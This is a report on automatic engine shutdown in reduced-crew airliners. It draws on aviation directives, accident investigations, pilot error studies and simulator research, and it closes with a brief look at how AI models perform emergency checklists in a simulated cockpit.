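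Signs of an internal fire only arm the Rolls-Royce system. However hot the cooling air gets, the system won't stop the engine unless the compressor also slows, which is a sign of a broken shaft. Pilots decide whether to shut the engine down for a fire alone.

Approval came quickly. Rolls-Royce announced the software on 3 December 2010, and three days later it was on every A380 with these engines. EASA issued an order on 13 December that gave operators ten flights to comply.

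Regulators have since required similar protection on twin-engine jets, which can spare an engine less easily than the four-engine A380. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2014-0192* (2014) covers the Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce plc Turbofan Engines* (2015) covers those on the 777. These are the best precedents for letting a machine stop an airliner's engine in cruise, because they apply in flight to aircraft with only one other engine.

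These functions are also very narrow. Shutting down an engine with a broken shaft loses little useful thrust, and a crew would have almost no chance of noticing the failure and moving the fuel switch before the disc burst. Shutting down the wrong engine, the mistake that makes a manual shutdown so dangerous, is unlikely because each controller reads the sensors on its own engine and cuts only that engine's fuel.

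Even this function has needed repeated correction. The 2014 order followed a Rolls-Royce investigation which found that the 787's controllers might miss some shaft failures. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0113* (2019) required another update for the A380, more than eight years after the original software, because the older versions might not protect the engine well enough. AIN's *FAA Issues AD on Honeywell ALF502/507* (2012) reported that the FAA ordered checks of the overspeed trip system on some Honeywell engines after two of them threw turbine blades out through their casings.

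A controller can also stop a healthy engine. In September 2000, the FAA acted on reports that Allison engines had shut down in flight without any command (FAA, 2000). It suspected a batch of controllers, identified by serial number. Before the next flight, operators had to make sure that no aircraft had suspect controllers on more than one engine. An aircraft with one suspect controller could keep flying for a while, but operators eventually had to replace them all.

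The FAA's current guidance on engine controls, *AC 33.28-3* (2014), treats electronic overspeed protection as something that can fail unnoticed. It calls for a test in every engine start-stop cycle, and if several circuits can trigger the protection, the tests should rotate through them. It also says that an uncontrolled overspeed should require at least two independent faults. An automatic fire shutdown would need similar tests, since it might go unused for years.

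### Too much thrust on the ground

An engine can occasionally stick at high power and stop responding to its thrust lever. For decades, manufacturers and regulators assumed that the crew would notice and shut it down with the fuel switch. *ANA 787 Engines shutdown during landing* (flash8 and Dave Therhino, 2020), a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, reproduces the FAA's account of how that changed. After an accident to a Saudi Arabian Airlines 737 in 1997, engineering studies showed that crews could not always be relied on to recognise the failure and deal with it safely. A committee of regulators and manufacturers advised against modifying existing aircraft, which suffered about one such failure in 10 million flight hours, but the FAA became much stricter about new designs.

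Boeing's answer was a function called thrust control malfunction accommodation (TCMA). In their patent, *Thrust control malfunction accommodation system and method*, Ostrom, Brown and colleagues explain that they did not leave the job to pilots because even a skilled and prompt crew may not be able to keep the aircraft on the runway. High thrust on one side pushes it sideways and lengthens its stopping distance. Older automatic limiters act only when a rotor exceeds a set speed, which an engine stuck at high thrust may never reach.

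TCMA compares the engine's actual power, usually measured by fan speed, with a limit set somewhat above the power the pilot has commanded. A healthy engine takes several seconds to slow after the pilot pulls the lever back to idle, so the limit also falls gradually, tracking the engine's normal slowdown with a margin above it. If the lever is at idle, the aircraft is on the ground and the power is still above the limit, the controller cuts off the fuel.

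The wiring lets this function stop the engine even if the pilot leaves the fuel switch at "run". Fuel flows only while that switch and two relays, one for each of the controller's channels, are all set to "run", so either channel can stop the engine alone. The controller uses one channel for its other work and keeps the second in reserve, but both monitor the thrust continuously, so that a fault in one does not remove the protection. However, a fault in either channel could also stop a healthy engine, and the pilot could not override it with the fuel switch. A diode in the circuit ensures that a fault inside the controller cannot stop the pilot from cutting off the fuel.

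Letting software shut down an engine without a person's consent makes sense on a runway, where an aircraft with no thrust rolls to a stop. The software also runs in flight, but it cannot cut the fuel until the aircraft is on the ground.

This leaves a gap in protection just before touchdown. According to the FAA's *Petition For Exemption* (2016), Boeing asked for relief from the rule that no single failure may endanger the aircraft, because a 787 might face unexpected high thrust in a strong crosswind. In an explanation reproduced on PPRuNe, the FAA accepted that pilots might be unable to control the aircraft in this situation on or very near the ground. But it considered the failure so rare, and the exposure so short, that it did not expect such an accident in the life of the 787 fleet. An automatic cutoff that worked in the air might have closed the gap, but it could also have stopped a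 healthy engine seconds before landing.

A fault can also disable the protection meant to guard against it. The UK CAA's *Consultation Paper Deviation UK.DEV.E.0001 Issue 1* (2024) describes a new engine controller in which one faulty processor could cause excess thrust and, by corrupting the lever signals passed between the two channels, disable the protection in both. Several specific errors would have to coincide. The unnamed applicant had never seen the processor cause excess thrust in service, and the UK regulator proposed letting each aircraft fly for up to 1,000 flights or three years while the manufacturer corrected the software. But two channels that exchange data are less independent than they appear, and a system that reads an engine's condition from the engine's own controller would have the same weakness.

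### Two healthy engines stopped together

On 17 January 2019, an All Nippon Airways 787 landed at Osaka's Itami airport with 118 people on board, according to FLYING. Both engines shut down as the crew selected reverse thrust, and the aircraft rolled to a stop about 8,000 feet down the runway. AVweb's *Engines Quit On Landing 787* reports that the crew spent 40 minutes trying to restart the engines before a vehicle towed the aircraft to the gate. Inspectors found nothing wrong with either engine. A Boeing service bulletin had warned that mishandling the reverse thrust controls could set off TCMA.

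The fullest explanation comes from Dave Therhino, an anonymous contributor to the PPRuNe thread who claimed to have seen a detailed report on an earlier 787 shutdown in 2016. He assumed the Osaka case was very similar.

In 2016, by this account, the aircraft floated just above the runway. Two radio altimeters showed a height of five feet or less, which allowed the reversers to unlock. The crew selected full reverse thrust before the wheels touched, then quickly moved the levers back to idle reverse. At touchdown, TCMA became active with the levers at idle and the engines still well above it. The engines were slowing down normally, but the software had not tracked the lever movements before touchdown, so it treated the remaining power as a malfunction. Both engines had received the same commands, and both stopped. Rolls-Royce later changed the software, he wrote.

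Boeing's patent described a better design, in which the software also runs in flight and the limit allows for the time an engine takes to slow down. If the forum account is right, the idea was sound and the fault was in how the engine manufacturer implemented it in its controller.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2022) traces a double engine shutdown on an Airbus A220 to a brief mismatch between actual and commanded thrust during the flight. The autothrottle had increased thrust to hold the aircraft's speed, and the pilot immediately pulled the levers back to idle. The software recorded the resulting mismatch as a malfunction. The engines ran normally for the rest of the flight, but the software kept the fault in memory and shut both down at touchdown. The aircraft also lost hydraulic power, which weakened its braking and could have sent it off the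 runway.

The correction changed the conditions for recording a fault and allowed the software to clear it during flight. It cost $170 per engine in labour. The pilots' union ALPA, which opposes flying with one pilot on duty, supported the order, and nobody proposed removing the automatic cutoff.

In both cases, having a separate controller on each engine did not help. The controllers ran the same software and received nearly the same inputs at the same moment, so they made the same mistake. The FAA's guidance on engine controls calls for extra precautions in design, testing or maintenance when every engine uses identical software. At Osaka the aircraft blocked the runway and had to be towed, but the same mistake in cruise would have left an airliner with no engine thrust.

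One PPRuNe user suggested blocking an automatic shutdown if the other engine has already stopped. The block would have to work even when both controllers reached their limits almost together. It would also reduce the separation between the engines, because each controller would depend on a message from the other engine. FAA guidance generally restricts such messages so that a false one cannot reduce thrust by more than 3%. A false message that the other engine had stopped would not reduce thrust, but it would disable the automatic shutdown when it might be needed.

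### Auxiliary power, descents and collision avoidance

An airliner's closest equivalent to an automatic engine fire drill is the fire response of its auxiliary power unit, the small turbine in the tail. If detectors sense a fire in the unit while an Airbus A320 is on the ground, the unit shuts down and its extinguisher discharges without anyone touching a switch. A horn outside alerts the ground staff, since there may be nobody on the flight deck. In flight, the crew must discharge the extinguisher themselves.

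The turbine gives no thrust, so a false alarm on a parked aircraft means losing only one bottle of gas and some electrical power. The system is a useful precedent for the technology because it completes the whole drill instead of just stopping the turbine.

Airliners can also perform some emergency manoeuvres automatically. On the Airbus A350, if the cabin loses pressure and the crew do not respond to the warning, the autopilot can start an emergency descent towards breathable air. Crews starved of oxygen quickly become unable to make decisions, so the descent cannot depend on their consent. The warning gives alert pilots time to respond themselves, and they can take back control during the descent.

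Collision avoidance works on an even shorter timescale. When two aircraft are on course to come dangerously close, their systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. On most airliners the pilots fly this manoeuvre by hand, but since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot that can fly it, first on the A380. The system responds to the calculated path of the other aircraft, and it is allowed to change only its own aircraft's vertical path, and only until the danger has passed.

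Both functions show that regulators will let automation fly a manoeuvre when people may be too slow or too ill to fly it. A pilot can stop a descent or level off within seconds, but restarting an engine takes much longer. These precedents therefore offer little support for automatic engine shutdown, though they do support automating the descent that normally follows one.

### Landing without a pilot's help

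Garmin Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020 for a single-engine Piper, can finish a flight after the pilot becomes incapacitated. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if it detects that the pilot is no longer responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts by radio what the aircraft will do, and lands. It brakes to a stop on the runway and only then shuts down the engine, so that the occupants can get out safely. A pilot who recovers can cancel Autoland by disconnecting the autopilot.

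The first reported use in a real emergency was in Colorado on 20 December 2025, on a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the cabin had lost pressure, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and the system had engaged automatically. The pilots were conscious but decided to leave the system in control and monitor it because of the icing, the mountains and the uncertain cause of the failure. Controllers nevertheless received automatic radio messages that the pilot was incapacitated.

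The landing is good evidence that Autoland can handle real weather, a real airport and an emergency nobody had rehearsed. It is weaker evidence that Autoland can fly unsupervised, because two pilots were ready to take over if it made a mistake. The radio message also matters for eMCO because it shows how a system can wrongly classify pilots as unable to act. That error may do no harm if the pilots agree with what the system does next, but before an engine shutdown it would take the decision away from people able to make it.

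Sikorsky has gone further by flying Black Hawk helicopters with nobody on board. It did so under ALIAS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA to develop automation that could be added to existing aircraft and take over much of a crew's work. In February 2022 an empty Black Hawk flew for 30 minutes over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and later that year the company used one to carry cargo in Arizona. A computer can evidently operate a large twin-engine helicopter from take-off to landing, at least in a planned demonstration.

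Cargo companies are interested in the same approach. In November 2023, Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, which many small freight operators use, with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. The company has been seeking FAA approval for its automation. The Caravan has only one engine, so there is no choice of which to stop, but an automatic shutdown in flight would commit the aircraft to a glide. If these projects enter service before eMCO does, they will provide experience with remote supervision and automatic landings, but much less with choosing between two engines.

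### Engine rooms with nobody in them

Merchant ships have used automatic engine shutdown for decades. SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, allows a ship to sail with its machinery spaces periodically unattended, typically at night while the engineers sleep. An automatic system monitors the machinery and must shut down the affected part if a serious malfunction creates immediate danger.

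SOLAS is more restrictive about the main engine, which the ship needs to steer as well as to move. The system may stop propulsion automatically only if continued running could cause serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion. For many lesser faults, such as high cooling water temperature, ships automatically slow the engine instead of stopping it. On newer ships, the system must normally warn the officer on the bridge before a slowdown or stop, early enough for the officer to consider the ship's surroundings and intervene.

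SOLAS makes an exception for failures that would wreck the machinery before a person could respond, such as overspeed. Maritime and aviation regulators have thus both accepted immediate shutdown of a machine that is about to destroy itself by spinning too fast.

For other failures, SOLAS has much more extensive requirements for alerting people. The alarm sounds in the cabin of the engineer on call and in the engineers' common rooms. If nobody attends to it within a set period, a general engineers' alarm follows. Ships may also have an override for the main engine's shutdown, guarded against accidental use and with a visible indicator that shows when somebody has activated it. A captain close to rocks may prefer to keep the engine running for another ten minutes, even if that ruins it.

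Automatic shutdowns that work as designed can protect each engine and still endanger the ship, as they did on the cruise ship Viking Sky. In March 2019, during a storm off Norway with almost 1,400 people on board, its engines shut down automatically because their lubricating oil pressure was too low. The ship lost all propulsion and drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground. Norway's accident investigators found that the tanks held too little oil for such heavy seas, so the ship's motion interrupted the supply. As in the two double shutdowns on landing, a common cause affected several engines at once.

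The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for SOLAS, has also been developing a code for autonomous ships, which is to start as voluntary guidance. Its drafters agreed that every such ship must have a human master in charge, although the master need not be on board. The drafts also provide for a fallback state that the ship can enter when it cannot continue normally.

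An engineer asleep on a ship has much in common with a resting pilot in eMCO, but a ship with an unattended engine room still has an officer on the bridge, who learns of the problem at once and can see whether the ship has room to drift. During a lone pilot's toilet break, nobody would be on the flight deck to do either. The aircraft also cannot stop and wait for the pilot to return, as a ship can for its engineer.

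### Would the same permission work in cruise?

The last row of the table applies the conditions behind the existing permissions to an engine fire on a twin-engine airliner with nobody at the controls. That row and the judgements in the third column are inferences, not findings by a regulator.

| Function | Trigger | What would be lost by stopping? | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine overspeed protection | Rapid temperature change, then a sudden slowing of the compressor | Very little, if the shaft really has broken | The crew receive a message afterwards |
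| TCMA | Lever at idle, excess power and wheels on the ground | Some braking and electrical power | The crew cannot prevent it |
| Auxiliary power unit fire, parked | Fire detectors | Electrical power and one bottle of gas | A horn alerts ground staff |
| Autoland's engine shutdown | Aircraft stopped on the runway | Nothing | A pilot can cancel the landing beforehand |
| Ship's main engine | Danger of serious damage or explosion | Steering and propulsion, which may be vital near land | The bridge is warned and may have an override |
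| Engine fire in cruise, empty flight deck | Fire detectors on one engine | Possibly the thrust that keeps the aircraft above high ground | Nobody could respond immediately |

A fire warning is a fairly good trigger compared with the others, because it comes from detectors on a particular engine. It is less reliable for telling when the fire is out, as United flight 328 showed.

For other failures, the signals that prompt a shutdown are much less reliable. In its guidance on engine controls, the FAA describes crews who shut down engines because the controller had sent them false readings. One example is a display showing zero oil pressure, which the engine's instructions may allow pilots to ignore in flight if the oil quantity and temperature look normal. A machine could make this comparison quite easily if it had been programmed to. But if the quantity or temperature reading also failed,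 the FAA expects a crew would probably shut the engine down, and a machine following the same instructions presumably would too.

The larger difference is that stopping an engine in cruise is not always safe. A burning engine may still produce thrust, and the other one may be damaged, short of oil or already shut down. The existing protections avoid this problem because each controller needs data only from its own engine, or because the aircraft is on the ground. An automated system for stopping a burning engine in flight would have to check the condition of both engines. It would need the kind of connection between engines that designers try to limit, and a way to detect false readings from the second engine.

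Who could correct a mistake also matters. In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the FAA sorts automation by task. "Assistive" automation helps a pilot do a task, while "supervised" automation can do it but needs a pilot to watch. "Alternative" automation can work without supervision but may leave some conditions to the pilot. "Autonomous" automation gives the pilot no means of doing the task, so it must respond properly in every possible operating condition.

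An automatic fire shutdown would probably count as alternative automation while a pilot was in the seat, because the pilot could still use the fuel switch. Once the pilot left, nobody could deal with the conditions that the designers had excluded, so the same equipment would have to meet something close to the autonomous standard while the seats were empty. The FAA has not applied its framework to this case, but its categories suggest that approval of the function with two pilots present should not automatically extend to times when the flight deck is empty, such as during a toilet break.

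A manufacturer could reasonably reply that the FAA's approach favours delegation, since it assesses individual tasks rather than the whole aircraft. Instead of running the entire engine fire checklist, the aircraft could have authority to close one fuel valve if both detector loops on that engine reported fire and the other engine was running normally. This task is narrower than having an AI model read and carry out a checklist, and engineers could test it much more thoroughly. But somebody still has to define "running normally", and the double shutdowns on the 787 and A220 came from definitions that seemed reasonable but failed when a crew moved the levers in an unusual order.

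Automatic systems on ships can reduce an engine's power before shutting it down, and an aircraft could take the same, more cautious first step. It could bring the affected engine to idle, wake the resting pilot and sound an alarm in the toilet. This is easy to reverse and would suit hot oil or vibration, where a delay might only damage an engine that was already faulty. It would work poorly for a fire, because an idling engine still receives fuel, and the fire would burn until somebody reached the fuel switch. Closing the fuel valve automatically would require authority that no regulator is known to have granted to a system on an airliner in flight.

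## How well do pilots handle an engine failure, in pairs and alone?

Having two pilots is a good but incomplete defence against shutting down the wrong engine. Crews have made this mistake with both pilots healthy and the instruments working, and one crew had almost 20 minutes to notice it. Nobody knows how often crews shut down the correct engine, because those flights usually end in ordinary landings that few people study. There is even less evidence on pilots flying alone, and the most relevant experiment tested hydraulic failures instead of engine failures.

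### Why crews confirm aloud

A pilot can stop the wrong engine through a slip or a mistake. In a slip, the pilot knows that the right-hand engine is on fire but moves the left-hand fuel switch. In a mistake, the pilot wrongly believes that the left-hand engine is on fire and moves its switch intentionally. Zon and Roelen describe cross-checking by a second pilot as a defence against both, and against lapses, in which a pilot forgets a step.

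Typically, one pilot names the lever or switch and puts a hand on it, and the other looks and agrees before anything moves. This takes a few seconds and works well against slips, because the second pilot can see the hand on the wrong side. It works less well against mistakes, because if both pilots have already decided that the left engine has failed, the second will look at the left switch and agree. Confirmation catches a mistake only if the second pilot has read the instruments independently.

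A checklist reply also confirms little if the pilot giving it has not looked at the item. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a study of routine airline flights, found that replying without looking was the second most common departure from checklist procedure.

### Three accidents

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London on its way to Belfast when a fan blade broke in its left engine. The aircraft shook, and the pilots smelled burning. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the instruments showed a problem with the left engine, including a maximum vibration reading, but neither pilot took this in. The captain suspected the right engine, partly because of his beliefs about how air reached the cabin. When he asked the first officer which engine it was, the first officer began to say the left, then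 said the right.

When the crew pulled back the right thrust lever, the shaking and the smell faded by coincidence. They had also disconnected the autothrottle, which let the damaged left engine settle at a lower power. Idling an engine before shutting it down is supposed to give a crew the chance to catch a mistake, but here the fading symptoms persuaded them that they had chosen the correct engine. They shut down the right engine about two minutes after the blade broke.

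Passengers and cabin crew had seen flames from the left engine. The captain told the passengers that he had shut down the right one, but nobody pointed out the contradiction. He later began reviewing what had happened, but a radio call interrupted him. The left engine failed just before landing, and the aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth, killing 47 people. The second pilot had not helped, because his answer sounded to the captain like independent support for a wrong guess.

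The second pilot was right on TransAsia flight 235. The twin-engine ATR 72 turboprop took off from Taipei on 4 February 2015 with 58 people on board. At about 1,200 feet, the crew received a warning that the right engine had failed. Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council found that the engine was still running. A faulty electrical connection had caused an automatic system to feather the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so that it gave no thrust.

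Within seconds, the pilot flying said he would pull back the left engine. The pilot monitoring, who was also a captain, asked him to wait and cross-check, then correctly identified the right engine as the failed one. Despite this, the pilot flying kept reducing power on the left engine and shut it down less than a minute after the warning. By the time he realised his mistake, the aircraft was too low for a restart to save it. It struck a road viaduct and fell into a river, and 43 people died.

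The most recent case, still unresolved, is Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800 that ran into a flock of birds while approaching Muan in South Korea on 29 December 2024. Newsbomb's *Έρευνα Νew York Times* summarises a New York Times reconstruction of what the pilots probably experienced. The first officer saw the birds and warned the captain. There were loud bangs, and the right engine's vibration reading rose to its maximum. Nine seconds after spotting the birds, both pilots called for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The newspaper concluded that they seemed to have made the crisis worse by acting too fast.

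The crew then shut down one engine. Chen, in *Jeju Air Pilots Shut Off Wrong Engine Before Fatal Crash, Probe Says*, reports that investigators found it was the left engine, which still had enough thrust for flight. Reuters' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* reports that the aircraft could have kept flying on the other, damaged engine. Both reports may be true, in which case the crew had two usable engines after the bird strike. The aircraft landed with its wheels up, ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board.

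It is unclear whether either pilot questioned the choice of engine. TRT World's *South Korea reports initial findings of Jeju Air crash* reports that investigators found feathers and bird blood in both engines, and that both flight recorders stopped just before the mayday call, with the aircraft at 498 feet. It also cites experts who blamed the concrete structure in the embankment for much of the disaster. 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) reports that in August 2026 police sought charges against officials over the crash. No final finding on the crew's actions is known, so it would be premature to count this crash as a simple wrong-engine error.

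The crews in all three accidents acted quickly, though they had more time. None of the accidents began with a fire warning for a specific engine, which is the clearest signal. At Kegworth and Muan, the pilots had to interpret shaking, noise and gauges. At Taipei, the warning correctly identified the side that had lost thrust, but the pilot flying acted on the other engine.

### How often do crews mishandle engine trouble?

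The main study, *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response*, dates from 1998. In it, the US and European aerospace industry associations (AIA and AECMA) examined accidents and incidents in which the crew mishandled a single engine problem that should not have endangered the aircraft. They estimated that about three such accidents a year happened worldwide in normal service, and about two more a year in training flights that simulated an engine failure.

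They also reported that the rate of these accidents per departure had stayed roughly level for years, although engines had become much more reliable. Crews were having fewer engine failures but apparently mishandling a larger share of them. A likely reason is that a pilot may now go a whole career without a real engine failure, so almost all practice comes from simulators.

This is an accident rate, not an error rate. Calculating how often crews respond wrongly would require a count of every engine malfunction and every wrong response, including a lever that a pilot pulled back and pushed forward again five seconds later. Crews have little reason to report mistakes like that. The three accidents a year are therefore a minimum for the number of wrong responses, and they can't be turned into a usable percentage to compare with a machine's error rate.

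A later FAA review suggests that the problem persisted. A team from engine and aircraft manufacturers studied the most severe engine-related events from 2001 to 2012, such as a complete loss of thrust in flight or the destruction of the aircraft. It found that operational factors, including how crews responded to malfunctions, drove the risk in established fleets, particularly those outside Part 121, the rules for US airlines. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about large airliners than about turbine aircraft in general.

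### Errors on ordinary flights

There is better data on how pilots use checklists when nothing is wrong. *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023), a review of the case for airliners with one pilot, reports that crews made an average of 3.2 checklist errors per flight and caught only 18% of their errors. Both figures cast doubt on the second pilot's value as a checker.

Both figures come from Dismukes and Berman's study. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 routine flights at three airlines and noted every departure from written procedure that he could see. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 monitoring, and 314 basic tasks such as setting up the aircraft's systems.

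The figure of 3.2 needs several qualifications. Dismukes and Berman mostly avoided the word "error" because some departures from procedure were sensible or hard to avoid. They also counted very small ones, such as the 140 cases in which a pilot was late with, or left out, the call that the aircraft had 1,000 feet to go before levelling off. One airline's ten checklists had 197 items, and a pilot could depart from procedure on each of them in several ways. The researchers estimated an error rate well below 1% per opportunity. About half the flights had two checklist deviations or fewer, while the others had between three and 13.

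Crews caught 18% of deviations overall, but only 14% of checklist deviations and 6% of monitoring deviations. They caught about half of the mistakes in configuring aircraft systems, where the consequences were easy to see, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. This matters for engine shutdown because it suggests that when one pilot skips a cross-check, the other hardly ever objects.

Other studies found that crews caught a larger share of errors. Dismukes and Berman cite earlier flight observations in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which crews detected and managed 63%. Their own figure is lower partly because they counted trivial deviations that a colleague might notice and politely ignore. They also had only one observer on each flight, so they could not check whether a second observer would have recorded the same things.

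Berman watched pilots run normal checklists on normal flights, so his observations can't show whether an emergency makes pilots more careful or overloads them. They do show that two people can miss the same thing repeatedly. Dismukes and Berman describe the loss of a Helios Airways 737 in 2005, after its crew missed a wrongly set pressurisation switch during their preflight procedures and on two later checklists. The pilots passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

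The same data also support having a second pilot. Catching 18% of 15 deviations per flight means catching nearly three. Not all of those catches came from the other pilot, and most of the deviations were harmless. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% had no visible effect. Still, across millions of flights a year, even if only a small share of the catches were important, they would prevent many accidents. An accident database omits these catches because it contains only the cases in which every check failed. Harris concedes that the number of errors second pilots trap is "unknown and unknowable".

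Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the other pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman took this as a reason to encourage first officers to speak up. In eMCO, a first officer left alone while the captain sleeps therefore loses the pilot more likely to catch a deviation.

### One pilot alone in an A350

The closest look at a lone pilot handling a failure comes from EASA-commissioned research on eMCO. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine two-pilot crews each flew two flights in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. All 18 pilots had flown the A350. The captain was always the resting pilot and the other pilot flew alone, partly so that captains would not settle everything by themselves before the resting pilot returned.

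Instead of sleeping, the captain went with a researcher to a briefing room or coffee bar. The researcher brought the captain back two or three minutes after the lone pilot pressed a call button. To represent sleep inertia, the captain then had to sit in their seat until 15 minutes after the call, without touching anything or joining in decisions.

On the flight from Munich to San Francisco, the fluid in one of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated about ten minutes after the captain left the other pilot alone. The on-screen checklist called for switching off that system's pumps. As the captain sat down again, the other system began to lose fluid. Together, the two failures left the flight controls relying on an electrical backup and lengthened the landing distance. The aircraft displayed a red instruction to land as soon as possible. The nearest suitable airports, in Iceland and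 the British Isles, were roughly the same flying time away.

On the other flight, from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the aircraft worked normally but a passenger fell ill. Over 35 minutes the cabin crew reported that he was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, then in urgent need of a hospital. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed.

The pilots rated their mental workload from zero to ten. The median for the lone pilots was 3.0 during the medical emergency and 7.9 during the hydraulic failures. The hydraulic median fell only to 6.8 once the captain was allowed to help. Two lone pilots gave the hydraulic failures a ten, and two gave them a zero. The figures for flying alone are probably too low, because six of the nine captains broke the 15-minute rule in the hydraulic scenario, several of them by starting on the landing calculations.

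All nine lone pilots switched off the correct pumps. Many read the checklist aloud and checked the panel carefully before pressing anything. This is encouraging, but nine pilots are too few to show that such errors are rare. Even if lone pilots chose the wrong pumps 28% of the time, about one in 20 groups of nine would make no mistakes. The aircraft had also diagnosed the fault for them. Several crews said that a vaguer failure would have been harder, and that an older, less automated Airbus would have been much harder to manage alone.

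One pilot did accidentally disconnect the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. A new warning alerted him, and he reconnected the autopilot at once. In a crew of two, the other pilot would have been there to point out the mistake, but here the aircraft's warning served that purpose.

The best-known error was one of judgement in the medical scenario, when a lone pilot chose to divert to Lisbon after overlooking the notice that the airport had closed. He realised this only when he was explaining the situation to the captain, and the crew went to Faro instead, losing a few minutes. The lone pilot found the error himself, but the captain's presence helped because explaining the plan to someone else exposed its flaw. A system that compares switch positions would not make a pilot explain the plan, although one that checked whether the chosen airport was open would have caught this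 mistake.

Crews revised other choices besides Lisbon. In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion without waiting for the captain to recover, and the crew later changed four of those choices. Of the six choices made before the captain was back in the seat, crews changed two. Other pilots waited, including one who continued towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain, with both hydraulic systems failing so that the captain could take part in the decision.

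Crews of two still had some problems. Three crews left the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft after touchdown, out of their landing calculations, although the failures had not affected the reversers. The landing distances they calculated were too long for any nearby runway, which left London, about an hour further away. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether these crews had forgotten the reversers or deliberately chosen a larger margin.

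Almost all the pilots were worried about losing the cross-check. One said that decisions took longer with nobody to double-check, which was bad for safety. The pilots also described how someone flying alone could read a controller's instruction back correctly but set a different heading on the autopilot. With no colleague to notice the mistake, the controller would believe all was well until the aircraft turned the wrong way. One senior first officer said that a diversion was not his decision, although he wanted to be allowed to start the process. Nearly all the pilots also mentioned peer pressure, which could make a lone pilot hesitate to wake a colleague, especially a captain, for something that might turn out to be minor.

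The experiment is seriously limited as evidence on engine shutdown, both because it included no engine failure and because it had no two-pilot comparison. No lone pilot had to choose between two engines or move a fuel switch. No crew faced the same hydraulic failures with both pilots present from the start, so the results cannot show how much worse one pilot was than two. A separate trial for EASA included an engine fire, but both pilots were awake and on the flight deck. Harris cites one direct comparison, from simulated A320 approaches and landings. Flying alone did not significantly raise workload in normal conditions, but workload and errors both rose in turbulence and when equipment failed.

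### Checking the pilot or replacing the pilot

Rutten and colleagues list three ways to protect irreversible actions when one pilot is alone. The pilot could wait until the other pilot has recovered from sleep, an automatic system could check the action before allowing it, or the aircraft could take the action itself, for example by shutting down the engine and extinguishing the fire. They offer this last option as a possibility and did not test it in their experiment.

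The accidents are good evidence for an automatic check. When a pilot reached for a thrust lever or fuel switch, the system could compare that side with the engine readings and warn the pilot if they disagreed. At Kegworth, the vibration reading would have contradicted the choice of the right-hand engine. At Taipei, the warning was already for the right-hand engine when the pilot flying pulled back the left one. At Muan, with birds in both engines, a simple comparison might not have given a clear answer. These are inferences from investigators' findings, since nobody appears to have tested such a system against the three flights.

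A machine that checks the crew's choice of engine also doesn't need to be as reliable as one that acts alone. Suppose, for illustration, that crews choose the wrong engine in one failure out of 1,000, and that the checker misses one in ten of those errors. If their errors are independent, the wrong engine is shut down only once in 10,000 failures. A machine that replaced the crew would have to be wrong less often than that to do better. In practice, the crew's and checker's errors would not be fully independent, because a false oil pressure reading could mislead both.

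The checker would have to give very few false warnings. If it warned against just 1% of correct shutdowns, those same 1,000 failures would produce about ten false warnings and only one true one. Pilots would soon learn to override it, and a crew facing a real fire would lose time doing so. It should therefore warn the pilot rather than lock the switch, at least until it has built up a long record in aircraft with two pilots.

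Pilots sometimes choose the wrong engine, and some advocates of automation treat this as a reason to take the decision away from them. The pilots' record alone does not justify replacing them. A manufacturer would also need to show that a machine chooses wrongly less often in the same situations, including confusing ones such as vibration without fire. The comparison would have to count the accidents that crews now prevent, which nobody has managed to measure.

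Pilots' errors are an even weaker argument for automation when the flight deck is empty. A lone pilot in the toilet cannot move the wrong switch, so an automatic check has no action to catch. A manufacturer could fairly argue that even an imperfect machine might then be better than leaving the engine to burn. But the flight deck would be empty only because the operator had chosen to leave one pilot on duty, and the test of an equivalent level of safety still requires matching two alert pilots in their seats.

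## How well do AI models carry out emergency checklists?

In a simulated cockpit, the best AI models can shut down a failed engine with few mistakes, but they are much less reliable when the engine is on fire. In the most detailed public test, the model with the highest overall score correctly handled an engine failure on a small twin-engine aircraft in 35 of 36 runs, but an engine fire on the same aircraft in only one of 12. The researchers gave the models no checklist, so the test measured what they could do from memory. A conventional program with the right checklist built in would not skip a step, but it could handle only failures its designers had foreseen.

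### Two ways to automate a checklist

A fixed program carries out steps that engineers wrote in advance, in the order and under the conditions they set. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can work without a prewritten sequence if software connects it to the controls. It can then read an instrument, choose an action, check the result and choose again.

The Cranfield prototype, written by Saunders and colleagues, was a fixed script that waited for the simulator's high oil temperature signal, then worked through the shutdown checklist on a timer. It would have left out the thrust setting for the healthy engine in every run. Engineers can find an omission like this in one test and correct it permanently, but the double shutdowns on the 787 and A220 show that rarer faults may go undetected until the aircraft is in service.

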